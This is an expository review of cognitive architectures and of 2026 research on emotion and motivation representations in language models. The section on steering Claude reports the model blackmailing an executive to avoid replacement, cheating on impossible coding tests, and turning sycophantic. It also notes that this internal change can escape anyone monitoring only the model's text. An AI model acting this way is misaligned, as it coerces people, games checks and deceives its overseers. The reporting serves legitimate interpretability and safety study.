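*NL2GenSym* uses a language model to generate Soar rules from ordinary language over several attempts. Soar runs the first set of rules, a second instance of the model examines the results and suggests improvements, and the first instance tries again. The system saves the best sets of rules as examples for later attempts.

Its developers tested it on water-jug problems, such as measuring one litre with a five-litre and a three-litre jug. More than 86% of its attempts to generate rules succeeded. The improved rules solved the problems in an average of 1.98 times the minimum number of decision cycles, about a thousandth of what the comparison methods needed. At that ratio, the one-litre problem, whose shortest solution takes five cycles, would take about ten.

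These gains are large, but the problem was a very familiar one. The system's library contained material from Soar's official website, including rules for filling a jug. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can adapt and improve rules of a known kind, but it is weaker evidence that the model could write rules for a task nobody had programmed in Soar before.

Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, asked ChatGPT to translate a simple counting program between the two architectures. They made six attempts in each direction:

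| Direction | Initial syntax errors | Average rounds of correction | Success after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R to Soar | 67% | 2.5 | 100% |
| Soar to ACT-R | 72% | 2.2 | 100% |

Soar and ACT-R divide up work differently, so even a counting program is awkward to translate between them. Soar handles some control automatically through substates and preferences, while an ACT-R version needs extra rules for it. An ACT-R rule that checks several buffers at once may need to become several steps in Soar. Experts corrected the model's mistakes and revised the prompts until each program ran and counted properly, so the final success rate reflects their work as well as the model's.

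Six attempts cannot produce a rate of 72%, so the error column must count something smaller than whole attempts. It is also unclear why the attempts averaged more than two rounds when all had succeeded after two. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which were old models by November 2026, so its results are weak evidence of how well newer models would translate. Its task, counting, is too simple to show whether a translation preserves ACT-R's predictions about human timing and errors.

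### LeCun's alternative: a world model with built-in costs

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, set out a different plan in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Sumers and colleagues mention it as a conceptual architecture for general intelligence. The design does not require language and centres on a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what will happen next, including the effects of the agent's own actions.

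A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module rates how bad each state would be. If *sₜ* is the state at step *t* and *aₜ* the action, the agent looks for the actions that minimise

total cost = Σ *C*(*sₜ*), where *sₜ₊₁* = prediction from *sₜ* and *aₜ*

The system carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again. A short-term memory keeps track of states and costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

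The cost *C* has two parts. Designers fix the intrinsic cost, which plays the role of pain, hunger and other basic drives, and the agent cannot change it. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. LeCun suggests that such anticipation would give machines something like emotions, so an agent that foresees damage would be in a state comparable to fear. Goals would then follow from lasting quantities, as in PSI, rather than from a sentence that the agent might fail to retrieve. The designers would still have to choose the right costs, as EMA's programmers had to choose utilities.

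Meta built the predictive part first. I-JEPA (2023) learned from images and V-JEPA (2024) from video by predicting abstract representations of missing parts rather than their pixels. V-JEPA 2 (2025) trained on more than a million hours of video, then learned the effects of actions from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how robot arms should pick up objects and place them elsewhere, in laboratories it had not seen in training.

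For each of these tasks, a person gave the robot a picture of the desired result, and the cost was the difference between the predicted state and that picture. V-JEPA 2 was therefore a test of planning with a learned world model, but it had none of the intrinsic costs that were supposed to supply drives and emotions.

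## Emotion and motivation inside language models

PsychoAgent has a stress level because its programmers created one, and LeCun's design would have a counterpart of pain for the same reason. Nobody wrote such variables into language models. But people's feelings affect what they write, so a network could predict text better by keeping track of those feelings. In 2026, several groups looked for signs that training on text had produced some similar variables without anyone designing them.

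Results about emotion in language models are easy to misread, because "having an emotion" can mean four things. A system represents an emotion if something inside it tracks that emotion, as a reader knows that a character in a novel is afraid. The emotion influences the system if this representation changes what it does. The system has an emotional state of its own if the state persists and concerns the system itself, as the water level of PSI's robot did. Finally, the system feels the emotion if it experiences it. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, an essay by Nicole Rust, compares emotion to memory to explain how a word can apply without experience. A laptop's memory stores and retrieves pictures, but nobody supposes that the laptop remembers them as a person does.

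### Emotion vectors in Claude

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) examines the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had Claude write short stories in which a character experiences each emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that Claude wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 stories, and that the instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms.

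The researchers then fed the stories back to Claude and recorded its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. For each emotion they calculated

emotion vector = average activation on its stories − average activation on the other emotions' stories

Suppose an activation consisted of only two numbers. If activations averaged (3, 1) on stories about fear and (1, 1) on all the others, the fear vector would be the difference, (2, 0), and any text that raised the first number would count as more fearful. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and the researchers also removed patterns common in neutral dialogue.

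Across a large collection of other documents, each emotion's vector was most active on passages that clearly involved that emotion. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reports that the main dimension along which the vectors differed correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is.

Barenholtz tested how much of this a far simpler method could reproduce. He used static word vectors, which give each word a fixed set of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, and averaged them over each story, ignoring word order. On stories that another group had generated under the same instructions, this method picked the right emotion out of 12 between 41% and 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. Stories about grief share vocabulary even if the word "grief" never appears. Success at sorting stories is therefore weak evidence that a model represents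 anything about emotions beyond the vocabulary that accompanies them.

Another of Anthropic's tests avoids this problem. A user tells Claude how much Tylenol, a painkiller, they have taken and asks for advice. As the dose rises to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active just before Claude replies. Only a number in the prompt changes, so Claude must be combining that number with what it knows about the drug. Barenholtz acknowledges that averaged word vectors cannot explain this result.

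### Jealousy in two parts

EMA's programmers wrote its appraisals as rules. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, asked whether eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families had learned two judgements behind jealousy, superiority and relevance. Superiority means that somebody else did better, and relevance means that the activity is central to how a person sees themselves.

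For each concept, Shou and Guan used up to 200 pairs of short texts that differed only in that concept. In one pair for superiority, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show, and the next singer either amazes the audience or forgets the words. They averaged the differences in activations between the paired texts to get a direction for superiority. They found directions for relevance and jealousy in the same way. As a control, they also found one for whether events happened on a Tuesday or a Thursday.

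They then removed the overlap between the superiority, relevance and weekday directions, and measured how well each predicted activity along the jealousy direction in new scenarios. In one scenario, a college baseball player who has dreamed of becoming the ace pitcher stays on the bench while his teammate gets the position. Superiority and relevance had strong positive weights in the later layers of all the models, while weekday had a weight near zero. Adding the superiority or relevance direction to a model's activations raised its jealousy ratings for mild scenarios, and subtracting it lowered the ratings for intense ones. The weekday direction had little effect.

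Shou and Guan conclude that superiority triggers jealousy in the models and relevance amplifies it, as in people. They cite a human experiment in which average envy rose from 1.0 to 2.1 when a superior person excelled at something irrelevant to the participant, and to 4.0 when it was relevant. But their regression only adds the two factors together. Testing whether relevance amplifies the effect of superiority, rather than adding to jealousy on its own, requires a term that multiplies them.

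The proportions don't clearly match either. Shou and Guan's key scores a scenario 5 for jealousy if both factors are present, 2 for superiority alone, and 1 otherwise. On average, superiority adds 2.5 points and relevance adds 1.5, but in the models' final layers relevance carried about as much weight as superiority, or more. The study supports the claim that models represent both factors and use them to judge a scenario, but it doesn't test whether models themselves become jealous.

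### Steering towards desperation

Anthropic's researchers gave Claude pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. Claude tended to prefer activities that activated vectors for pleasant emotions. The researchers also changed Claude's activations directly through steering, which adds or subtracts a vector while the model is running. Adding a vector for a pleasant emotion while Claude read an option made it more likely to choose that option.

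In a more dramatic test, Claude played an e-mail assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the company's e-mails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, an early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of trials across a set of similar scenarios. The version that Anthropic released rarely does so. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the rates with steering as 72% for more "desperate" and zero for more "calm". These and other results from Anthropic and Williams show how specific the effects were:

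| Steering | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| More "desperate" | Blackmailed more often, and cheated more on impossible coding tasks |
| More "calm" | Stopped blackmailing, and cheated less |
| More "happy" or more "sad" | Blackmailed less often |
| More "angry" | Blackmailed more often at moderate strength; at high strength, told the whole company about the affair |
| Less "nervous" | Blackmailed more often |
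| More "loving" | Became more sycophantic |

Steering with "desperate" increased blackmail, while steering with either "happy" or "sad" reduced it. Neither the pleasantness of the emotion nor steering alone therefore explains the increase, which is good evidence that the content of the representations influences behaviour.

The influence may not show in what Claude writes. In the coding tasks, no honest solution could pass the tests. When the researchers reduced "calm", Claude cheated and its text included outbursts in capital letters. When they increased "desperate", it cheated just as much, but its reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. PARRY's anger, by contrast, was visible in its replies because its programmers had attached angry sentences to it. Someone monitoring only Claude's text could miss an equally important internal change.

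Steering also affects small models and models other than Claude. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* tested models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and found that steering changed behaviour at every size.

Anthropic calls what it found "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble human emotion and are driven by representations of emotion concepts. It says the findings do not show whether Claude feels anything, and that Claude does not necessarily have emotions the way a person does.

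### Does influence amount to emotion?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that even "functional emotions" is too strong a term for what language models have. For them, an emotion must interpret a situation in context and reorganise processing in response, but it doesn't require a body or conscious feeling. Fear, for example, narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and increases the motivation to escape. These changes last for the episode and then fade.

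Goldenberg and Gross give Claude partial credit for interpretation, since its representations follow the context. They object that each emotion has one consistent vector, whereas brain activity during human fear varies widely between people and occasions. This objection is less convincing because Anthropic's method averages over many stories, so it would produce a single vector for fear even if the activations varied a great deal from story to story.

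Goldenberg and Gross's point about reorganisation is stronger. The Anthropic study measured what Claude said, preferred and did, rather than how it worked. They add that each pass through the network has a fixed structure, and that the emotion vectors affect output in the same way as any other feature of the context. PSI comes closer to what they ask for, because its modulators changed how it planned, whatever it was planning.

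There are hints that emotion-like states can change how a language model works through a problem. Williams describes a study in which Han and colleagues trained a small model on a maze with rewarding and punishing tiles, then extracted a direction for each. Steering towards punishment made the model less confident in its answers to factual questions. On other tasks, it also fell into loops of self-doubt, interrupting sound reasoning to start again. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a related finding that Llama-3.2-3B gave extra weight to emotional parts of a message while composing its reply. But this differs from an emotion reducing attention to everything else.

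Neither study shows the coordinated, sustained change that Goldenberg and Gross describe. An experiment could test for this by steering a model towards fear during a long task and measuring whether it considered fewer options, ignored more irrelevant material and decided in fewer steps. Dörner and Starker did the reverse when they froze PSI's modulators and counted the nuggets it found.

### Motivation on a scale from 0 to 100

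Goldenberg and Gross find motivation, among other things, missing from language models. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the models' behaviour rather than their activations. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks. The models did the tasks in separate sessions, and another language model graded the results. The motivation ratings were stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 when the models were asked twice. The models gave high ratings to explaining computer code and low ratings to counting to a billion.

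| What the researchers compared with the rating | Rating before the task | Rating after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of the work | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Apparent effort | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Length of the response | 0.18 | 0.30 |

These correlations are averages across the models. Ratings also predicted choices. When a model picked the same task from a pair twice, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other.

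The correlations are about as large as those psychologists find between motivation and performance in people, but they have a simpler explanation. The type of task alone accounts for 68% of the variation in ratings. A model may give low ratings to tasks that it can't do well, or that people call tedious, without any motive affecting its work. Following people's opinions would also explain why the models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which none of them could do but many people would like to. Across 60 tasks, their ratings correlated at 0.47 with how motivated people expected a typical human to be.

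Nahum and colleagues' best evidence comes from keeping the task the same and changing the words before it. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference lowered its rating, apparent effort and quality of work. Promises of money and other encouragement raised the ratings but had mixed effects on the work. The discouraging message also said there was no point in trying hard, which a model trained to follow instructions may treat as permission to do less.

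The study shows that language about motivation influences models, and that the models' reports help predict what they do. Nahum and colleagues say only that the models behave "as if" they have motivation, and do not claim to have found an internal state. In PSI, a need kept growing while the robot was busy with something else, whereas this experiment did not require a motive to last from one session to the next.

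### Recognising a feeling and answering it

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models from 2025 on 480 items in both English and Chinese. Some items have answers that experts chose in advance. They cover perception, such as naming the emotion behind a remark, and cognition, such as predicting how somebody will feel or judging how serious a crisis is. Others test interaction by comparing pairs of replies to a distressed user, which yields an Elo rating like a chess player's. These are four of the nine:

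| Model | Accuracy, Chinese | Accuracy, English | Elo, Chinese | Elo, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3% | 57.4% | 1,088 | 1,041 |
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 53.8% | 825 | 949 |
| Doubao-seed-1.6 | 54.2% | 49.7% | 1,252 | 1,080 |
| Kimi-k2 | 51.8% | 46.9% | 1,214 | 1,263 |

GPT-5 was more accurate than Kimi-k2 in both languages, but it won only 1.4% of their English comparisons, excluding draws. In one Chinese example, a woman has cooked an anniversary dinner, and her husband comes home late without a gift. She mentions that he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao identified this contrast as what hurt her. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and moved on to a list of solutions. GPT-5's rank also varied across interaction skills. In English, it came second at helping users manage their emotions and last at sounding natural.

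All the models scored lower on hidden emotions than on open ones, and none scored above 38.3% on hidden emotions in English. The scoring may partly explain this, because a model had to choose from 62 emotions and match the experts exactly. In one example, a junior employee responded to vague criticism by asking for specific suggestions. Most models answered "grievance" and the experts chose "aversion/dissatisfaction", though a reader might accept either.

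The results for interaction don't depend on those labels, and they show that a model can represent a feeling accurately and still reply poorly. Lv and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings rewards formulaic sympathy. In the army's virtual humans, by contrast, one set of appraisals helped the sergeant both interpret a question and word his answer. Lv and colleagues' test measures skill with other people's emotions, not whether a model has any of its own.

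### Whose state is it, and how long does it last?

Designers of cognitive architectures usually knew whose emotion a variable stood for, such as a story character's in BORIS or the program's own in DAYDREAMER. Claude's emotion vectors distinguish the speaker from the other person in the conversation, but Claude uses the same set whether the speaker is the user, a fictional character or Claude itself. Williams considers this a serious gap, because knowing that a friend is upset differs from being upset.

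Anthropic also describes the vectors as mainly "local", meaning that they represent the emotion most relevant to the current or upcoming text and do not continuously track Claude's own state. If Claude writes a story about a frightened character, the vectors represent that character's emotions and may return to representing Claude's situation when the story ends. In EMA or the Michigan model, by contrast, a mood would build up across these events.

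Berg and Kaiser (2026) show in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* that steering a model can affect it after the steering stops. They had seven models write about two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. While the models processed the finished text again, the researchers steered them in a pleasant or unpleasant direction, but only during the passages about one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked each model which zone it would continue in.

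The text was the same in every condition, so any difference had to come from the cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier text. In five of the seven models, more pleasant steering reliably made the steered zone more attractive. In one model family that Berg and Kaiser followed through training, this effect was almost absent after training on text prediction alone and appeared mainly when developers trained the model on preferred and rejected answers.

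This influence lasts within one conversation, but the pleasantness seems to have become a property of the zone rather than a record of how the model felt. The effect was about as large when the passages described somebody else's visit, and it also changed the models' predictions about which zone a newcomer would choose. Juvina's version of ACT-R similarly attaches a value to a memory.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that an emotion belongs to an agent only if three further conditions hold. The agent must have something of its own to regulate, as a body does. Its emotional episodes must add up to a history, and it must have a model of itself that connects this history to lasting values. Some hand-built systems partly met these conditions in a simple form. PSI had needs, and DAYDREAMER stored past episodes. PsychoAgent adds a history through code outside the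 language model. No one has shown that current language models meet the conditions by themselves.

### Evidence about feeling

Asking a model whether it feels anything proves little, because it learned to talk about feelings from people who have them. Williams suggests looking for behaviour motivated by pleasure and pain, including actions aimed at the feeling itself. For example, a person with a headache may take a painkiller, which relieves the pain without changing its cause. Williams found no test of this kind in the three studies he examined, including Anthropic's.

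Berg and Kaiser ran an experiment on a single model, OLMo-2-32B. They told it that they had applied an "adjustment" to its internals, without saying what the adjustment did. They let it produce some text and gave it tools to control the adjustment. The model regularly removed unpleasant steering, and did so more often when the steering was stronger. It removed steering in random directions significantly less often. It did not tend to give itself pleasant steering.

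Removing the steering resembles taking a painkiller, but the model could also read the text it had just written while steered. It may have removed the steering to correct an apparent fault, because that text sounded distressed. Hiding the text from the model before it chose would help to separate these explanations. Even a clear preference for ending an unpleasant state would not show that the model experiences it, and Berg and Kaiser leave that question open.

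## Why the hand-built architectures fell behind

The hand-built architectures began with goals, and often affect, which their designers specified in detail, but none of the systems could read ordinary text. Language models learned fluent English first, and researchers are still working out what emotion or motivation, if any, they have.

| System | Where goals come from | What affect does | How it handles language | Where knowledge comes from | Hardest test passed |
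|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARRY | Fixed by programmers | Selects the kind of reply | Keywords and stored sentences | Written by hand | Judges couldn't tell its transcripts from a patient's, but random replies did as well |
| DAYDREAMER | A stored list, plus goals set off by emotions | Selects what to imagine | Set phrases in, simple sentences out | Written by hand, plus stored episodes | Used a lesson from a daydream in one later encounter |
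| Soar | Programmers or instructors; impasses create subgoals | Source of reward in an experimental version | Hand-written grammar | Mostly hand-written rules, made faster by chunking | Flew about 700 missions in a 48-hour exercise |
| CogAff | Mechanisms that generate motives | Disrupts attention | No component for it | Written by hand | A partial program got into a perturbant state |
| Army's virtual humans | Hand-written task models | Guides coping, topic and wording | Speech grammar of 16,000 utterances | Written by hand | Most of 15 cadets found the characters quite natural |
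| IDA and LIDA | Built-in drives | Meant to guide attention and learning | A few dozen kinds of e-mail (IDA) | Written by hand; LIDA also learns from broadcasts | Navy staff playing sailors approved of IDA's work |
| PSI and MicroPsi | Needs | Adjusts the style of thinking | None in the island game | Partly learned from pleasure and displeasure | Did better on the island with working modulators than with fixed ones |
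| CLARION | Drives | Shapes appraisal and choice of goal | Labels for feelings | Skills learned from reward, and rules extracted from them | Accounted for human data on skill learning |
| ACT-R | Usually the modeller | Biases memory and choice of rule in some versions | Small separate models | Hand-written facts and rules, tuned by practice | Predicted response times without adjusted numbers |
| Generative Agents | Text in the prompt | Importance scores affect recall | A language model | Text the model learned from, plus stored observations | Seemed more believable than versions with less memory |

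PSI and CogAff, which account for motives in the most detail, hardly use language. Generative Agents can talk about almost anything, but four of its agents failed to plan for a party they had said they were interested in. The tests in the last column, such as a military exercise, a panel of psychiatrists and a robot on an island, measure such different things that nobody can rank the systems by their results.

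### Knowledge written by hand

The usual explanation is that people had to write the systems' knowledge by hand, and these projects largely support it. The army's virtual humans needed new task models for a new scenario, and DAYDREAMER needed new rules and wording for a single new interest. If each subject takes about as much work as the last, a team can cover the missions of fighter pilots, as TacAir-Soar's builders did, but not everything a stranger may bring up in conversation.

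STARS, a later Soar system, used a language model to supply much of the task knowledge, and the Soar agent completed most of its tasks after one lesson. Soar's control machinery was evidently good enough for these tasks once it had the knowledge, but this doesn't show that Soar could have acquired the knowledge, or the language, by itself.

PSI and CLARION learned from reward, ACT-R from repeated examples, and Soar from conclusions it had already reached, but none of them could have learned much from a large body of text. A reward measures how well an action turned out, so a learner has to act to get one. A system that predicts text can be corrected at every word, because the next word is the right answer. A million words therefore provide about a million corrections, and nobody has to label them.

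### The turn to statistics around 1990

Researchers working only on language faced the same problem, and many of them abandoned hand-written rules decades before language models became large. Hall, Jurafsky and Manning traced the change in about 12,500 computational linguistics papers in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*. Their program grouped words that tend to occur together into topics, and they measured each topic's share of the papers from 1978 to 2006.

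Probabilistic methods began to rise in 1988. Formal semantics, story understanding and plan-based dialogue declined most steeply. BORIS had belonged to story understanding, and the army's sergeant later depended on ideas from plan-based dialogue. The new methods came partly from outside the field, from speech recognition, a branch of electrical engineering. Of the ten 1988 papers that best matched the statistical topics, six dealt with speech or came from people who had already published on speech recognition. These word counts show what researchers wrote about, but not which methods worked.

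In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), Kenneth Church, who wrote one of those ten papers, gives practical reasons for the change. Funding for AI had collapsed between 1987 and 1993, and the field had spent years on problems that were too hard. He and his allies proposed easier ones, such as labelling each word as a noun or a verb. They also had far more data. A collection of one million words seemed large in the early 1980s, but by 1993 some institutions had hundreds of millions or even billions of words.

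A typical method of the time was the n-gram, which predicts a word from the few words before it. For three-word sequences, the estimate is

P(third word | first two words) = count of all three together ÷ count of the first two

If "the dog" occurs 200 times in a collection of text and "the dog barked" occurs 10 times, the estimated probability of "barked" after "the dog" is 5%. A bigger collection improves the estimates and covers more sequences without any change to the program. NL-Soar's coverage could improve only when somebody wrote more grammar.

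N-grams miss any connection between words that are further apart than the sequence is long, as Noam Chomsky pointed out in the 1950s. His argument relied on center-embedding, where one clause sits inside another, as in Lewis's sentence about the dog, the man and the cat. Church accepts the argument but adds that real text rarely contains more than two or three levels of embedding, and that attempts to handle unusual long-distance connections tended to break more cases than they fixed. Lewis had tested NL-Soar on exactly these rare constructions, and handling them perfectly would have done little to improve a system's performance on newspaper text.

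Church thought that the 2010s might bring a return to Chomsky's side of the argument. Neural networks came back instead, as *Future of Computational Linguistics* (2021) notes, and they could learn connections across much longer stretches of text. They also kept improving as they got larger. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019. A year later, GPT-3 had 175 billion and could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 15 million times as much text as the collection that once seemed large.

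Scale explains how large the gap between the hand-built architectures and statistical methods became, but not how it began. These methods were taking over while NL-Soar was still new, and before Laird's group started TacAir-Soar. The architectures were therefore already behind in their coverage of ordinary text some thirty years before GPT-3, when computers were small and statistical methods were crude.

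### The Bitter Lesson and a reply

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) argues that across AI, methods that use more computing eventually beat methods based on human knowledge, because computing keeps getting cheaper. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Many researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess were dismayed, and objected that people don't play that way. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

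Each time, according to Sutton, adding human knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but then progress levels off, and a breakthrough comes from search or learning on a larger scale. He concludes that systems designed around "how we think we think" are eventually outperformed.

Sutton does not discuss cognitive architectures, and they fit his lesson only in part. He wants researchers to build in general methods and let the system discover the contents of its mind. Newell and his colleagues had similarly separated fixed machinery from changeable knowledge, and Soar relies heavily on search, one of the two methods Sutton recommends. But Soar needs operators and some knowledge of what they do before it can search, and people wrote most of both. A faster computer would have let NL-Soar read faster, but it would still have covered the same three-quarters of a textbook's basic grammar.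 Extra speed wouldn't count as an improvement in ACT-R, because the theory sets the duration of each step to match people.

Within about a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human design had only moved to other parts of the work. Engineers had built into image-recognition networks the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, because learning it would have multiplied the amount of training needed. People also chose each network's structure and labelled its training pictures. The networks still lacked some useful knowledge. One mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, although any driver knows that stop signs are red. Brooks wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity. He estimated that a self-driving car's computers use about 2,500 watts and a human brain uses 20.

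Brooks was right that the approach still needs human work. Engineers designed the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and they decide what text to train it on. But nobody has to repeat that work for each new subject, as the army's programmers had to for each new scenario. His point about labels applies less to text, although developers use people's judgements in later stages of training. His warnings about cost have also held up, but as gains from each chip slowed, the companies with the largest budgets bought more chips. Sutton therefore predicted the outcome for language better than Brooks did, although Brooks better explains who could afford to take part.

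### Eighty-four architectures and few shared tests

Some explanations concern the researchers rather than their methods. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) found 195 cognitive architectures in 17 surveys, catalogues and other sources, and report an estimate of about 300 in all. They studied 84, of which 49 were still active, choosing mainly those with a working implementation, several peer-reviewed papers and at least one practical application. These criteria excluded CogAff, which they class as philosophical. Most surveys covered the same dozen or so architectures, including Soar, ACT-R, CLARION and LIDA.

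According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, each architecture started from different premises, which made comparison and evaluation difficult. Only a few, such as Soar, ACT-R, LIDA and Sigma, explicitly aimed at general intelligence. Others dealt with one ability, such as attention, or one job, such as inspecting surfaces or composing music. An architecture's abilities are also hard to list. Their survey credits each architecture with everything that any of its agents has done, so Soar gets credit for the vision of Rosie, a Soar agent, although Soar itself has no perceptual system for physical sensors.

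Kotseruba and Tsotsos left deep learning out of their otherwise very inclusive survey of the field. They thought researchers were applying deep learning mainly to practical problems, and that although some of DeepMind's models showed cognitive abilities in limited domains, they did not form a unified model of intelligence. That was a reasonable judgement in 2016, and they expected deep learning to play some part in future architectures. Deep learning soon overtook the architectures they had surveyed in language.

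Research on hand-built architectures was split among many groups with few common tests, which made it harder to tell which mechanisms were worth keeping. Statistical language research was also split among many groups, but they could run their programs on the same text, compare error rates and copy the methods that worked better. The Newell Test had 12 criteria, but it ranked each theory only against that theory's own performance on the other criteria.

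The designers of these architectures probably disagreed less than the number of projects suggests. By 2017 the designers of Soar, ACT-R and Sigma could list many shared assumptions. A single large project built on those assumptions would have avoided much duplicated work, but somebody would still have had to write its knowledge of language.

### DARPA's programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to bring such work together. In 2005 it requested proposals for theories and architectures of human cognition based on psychology and neurobiology, according to a copy of the call posted to a mailing list (Allbright, 2005, *DARPA Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures Program*). The ultimate goal was to implement them as computer models in a later phase. The first phase began in October 2005 and was due to last until about November 2006, according to Rutgers'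 *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience*. One team finished that phase with a specification for an architecture that would learn and behave socially in virtual worlds.

In August 2007, Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* still described a Grand Challenge, a public contest between brainlike systems, as a possible outcome of the programme. Such a contest would have given the field the shared test it lacked. By 2009, the organisers of a symposium on the same subject were calling the programme "the closed DARPA program" in an announcement reproduced in Conscious Robots' *BICA. Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures 2009*.

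A year is very little time for this kind of work. TacAir-Soar took five years to reach its major exercise, even though it started from an architecture that was already about ten years old. Some groups got no funding. Goertzel (2005) complained online that DARPA had turned down his company without explanation, and that another agency had rejected a proposal despite nearly the highest marks from reviewers. He blamed politics, which is a common complaint among rejected applicants.

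A lack of funding may well explain why these particular designs went no further, but it is a poor explanation for the field as a whole. The army paid for the virtual humans for years, and the Navy supported the five-year project that produced IDA. DARPA itself gave Carnegie Mellon $7 million for just the first phase of a five-year contract to build RADAR, an office assistant that would learn from its user. Church's account also weakens this explanation, because the statistical researchers started out in some of AI's worst years for funding. They won support by working on small problems where they could show measurable progress, which is harder to do with an unfinished mind.

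### A different aim, and Centaur

Many architects wanted to explain how people think rather than build the most capable system, and such an explanation has to include what people can't do. ACT-R's inability to hold a long list of digits therefore counts in its favour, as does NL-Soar's trouble with "The horse raced past the barn fell", because people have the same limits. On this view, it makes little sense to say that the architectures lost to language models, because a more capable system isn't necessarily a better explanation of human thought.

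This defence has some force, but Newell included language among the things a unified theory should explain, and the architectures explained only small parts of it. Since 2025 they have also had a rival in predicting human behaviour. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained further on the choices people made in psychology experiments.

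The researchers first transcribed 160 experiments into ordinary language, covering about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. Each transcript contains the instructions, then everything one participant saw and did. The researchers left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They corrected the model only on the participants' responses. Training took about five days on a single processor.

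They tested Centaur on people it had not seen, then on new versions of familiar experiments, and then on new kinds of task. The score is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice that a person actually made, so lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
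| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice between three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | No suitable model |

A score of 0.44 means that the model typically assigned a probability of 64% to the person's actual choice, and a score of 0.56 means 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Llama's result in the first row is perhaps more surprising, because Llama had no special training on these choices and still came close to models that psychologists had designed to predict them.

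Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with 14 cognitive and statistical models, each suited to one type of task, such as a theory of choices between gambles. They did not compare it with ACT-R, Soar or CLARION as a whole. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) also points out that researchers normally fit such models to each person separately, whereas this comparison used one set of parameters for everyone. In the test with three options, the specialised model also had to use settings from a task with two. Its score of 0.98 is not much better than the 1.10 expected from guessing.

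### What Centaur's critics found

Namazova and colleagues had Centaur generate a whole series of choices instead of predicting a person's next one. A model can predict choices well but generate them badly. Suppose someone picks one slot machine 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and picks the other one 50 times. A rule that always predicts the previous choice will be wrong only once after the first choice, but if used to generate choices, it will never switch. Centaur showed a milder form of this problem. In a game where the better option changed halfway through, it adapted only weakly on average, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all. Llama without the extra training behaved more like the simple learning model that had generated the data.

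In the horizon task, people explore more when they have more choices left to make. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur failed to reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had used the same task and reported that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. Both findings can be true, since a model can match people's average score while making different choices.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested what Centaur was responding to. They took the four tasks on which it did best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur got worse, but it still beat the specialised models on all four. When they removed everything except the sequence of responses, it beat those models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns in the data and does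 not truly understand instructions.

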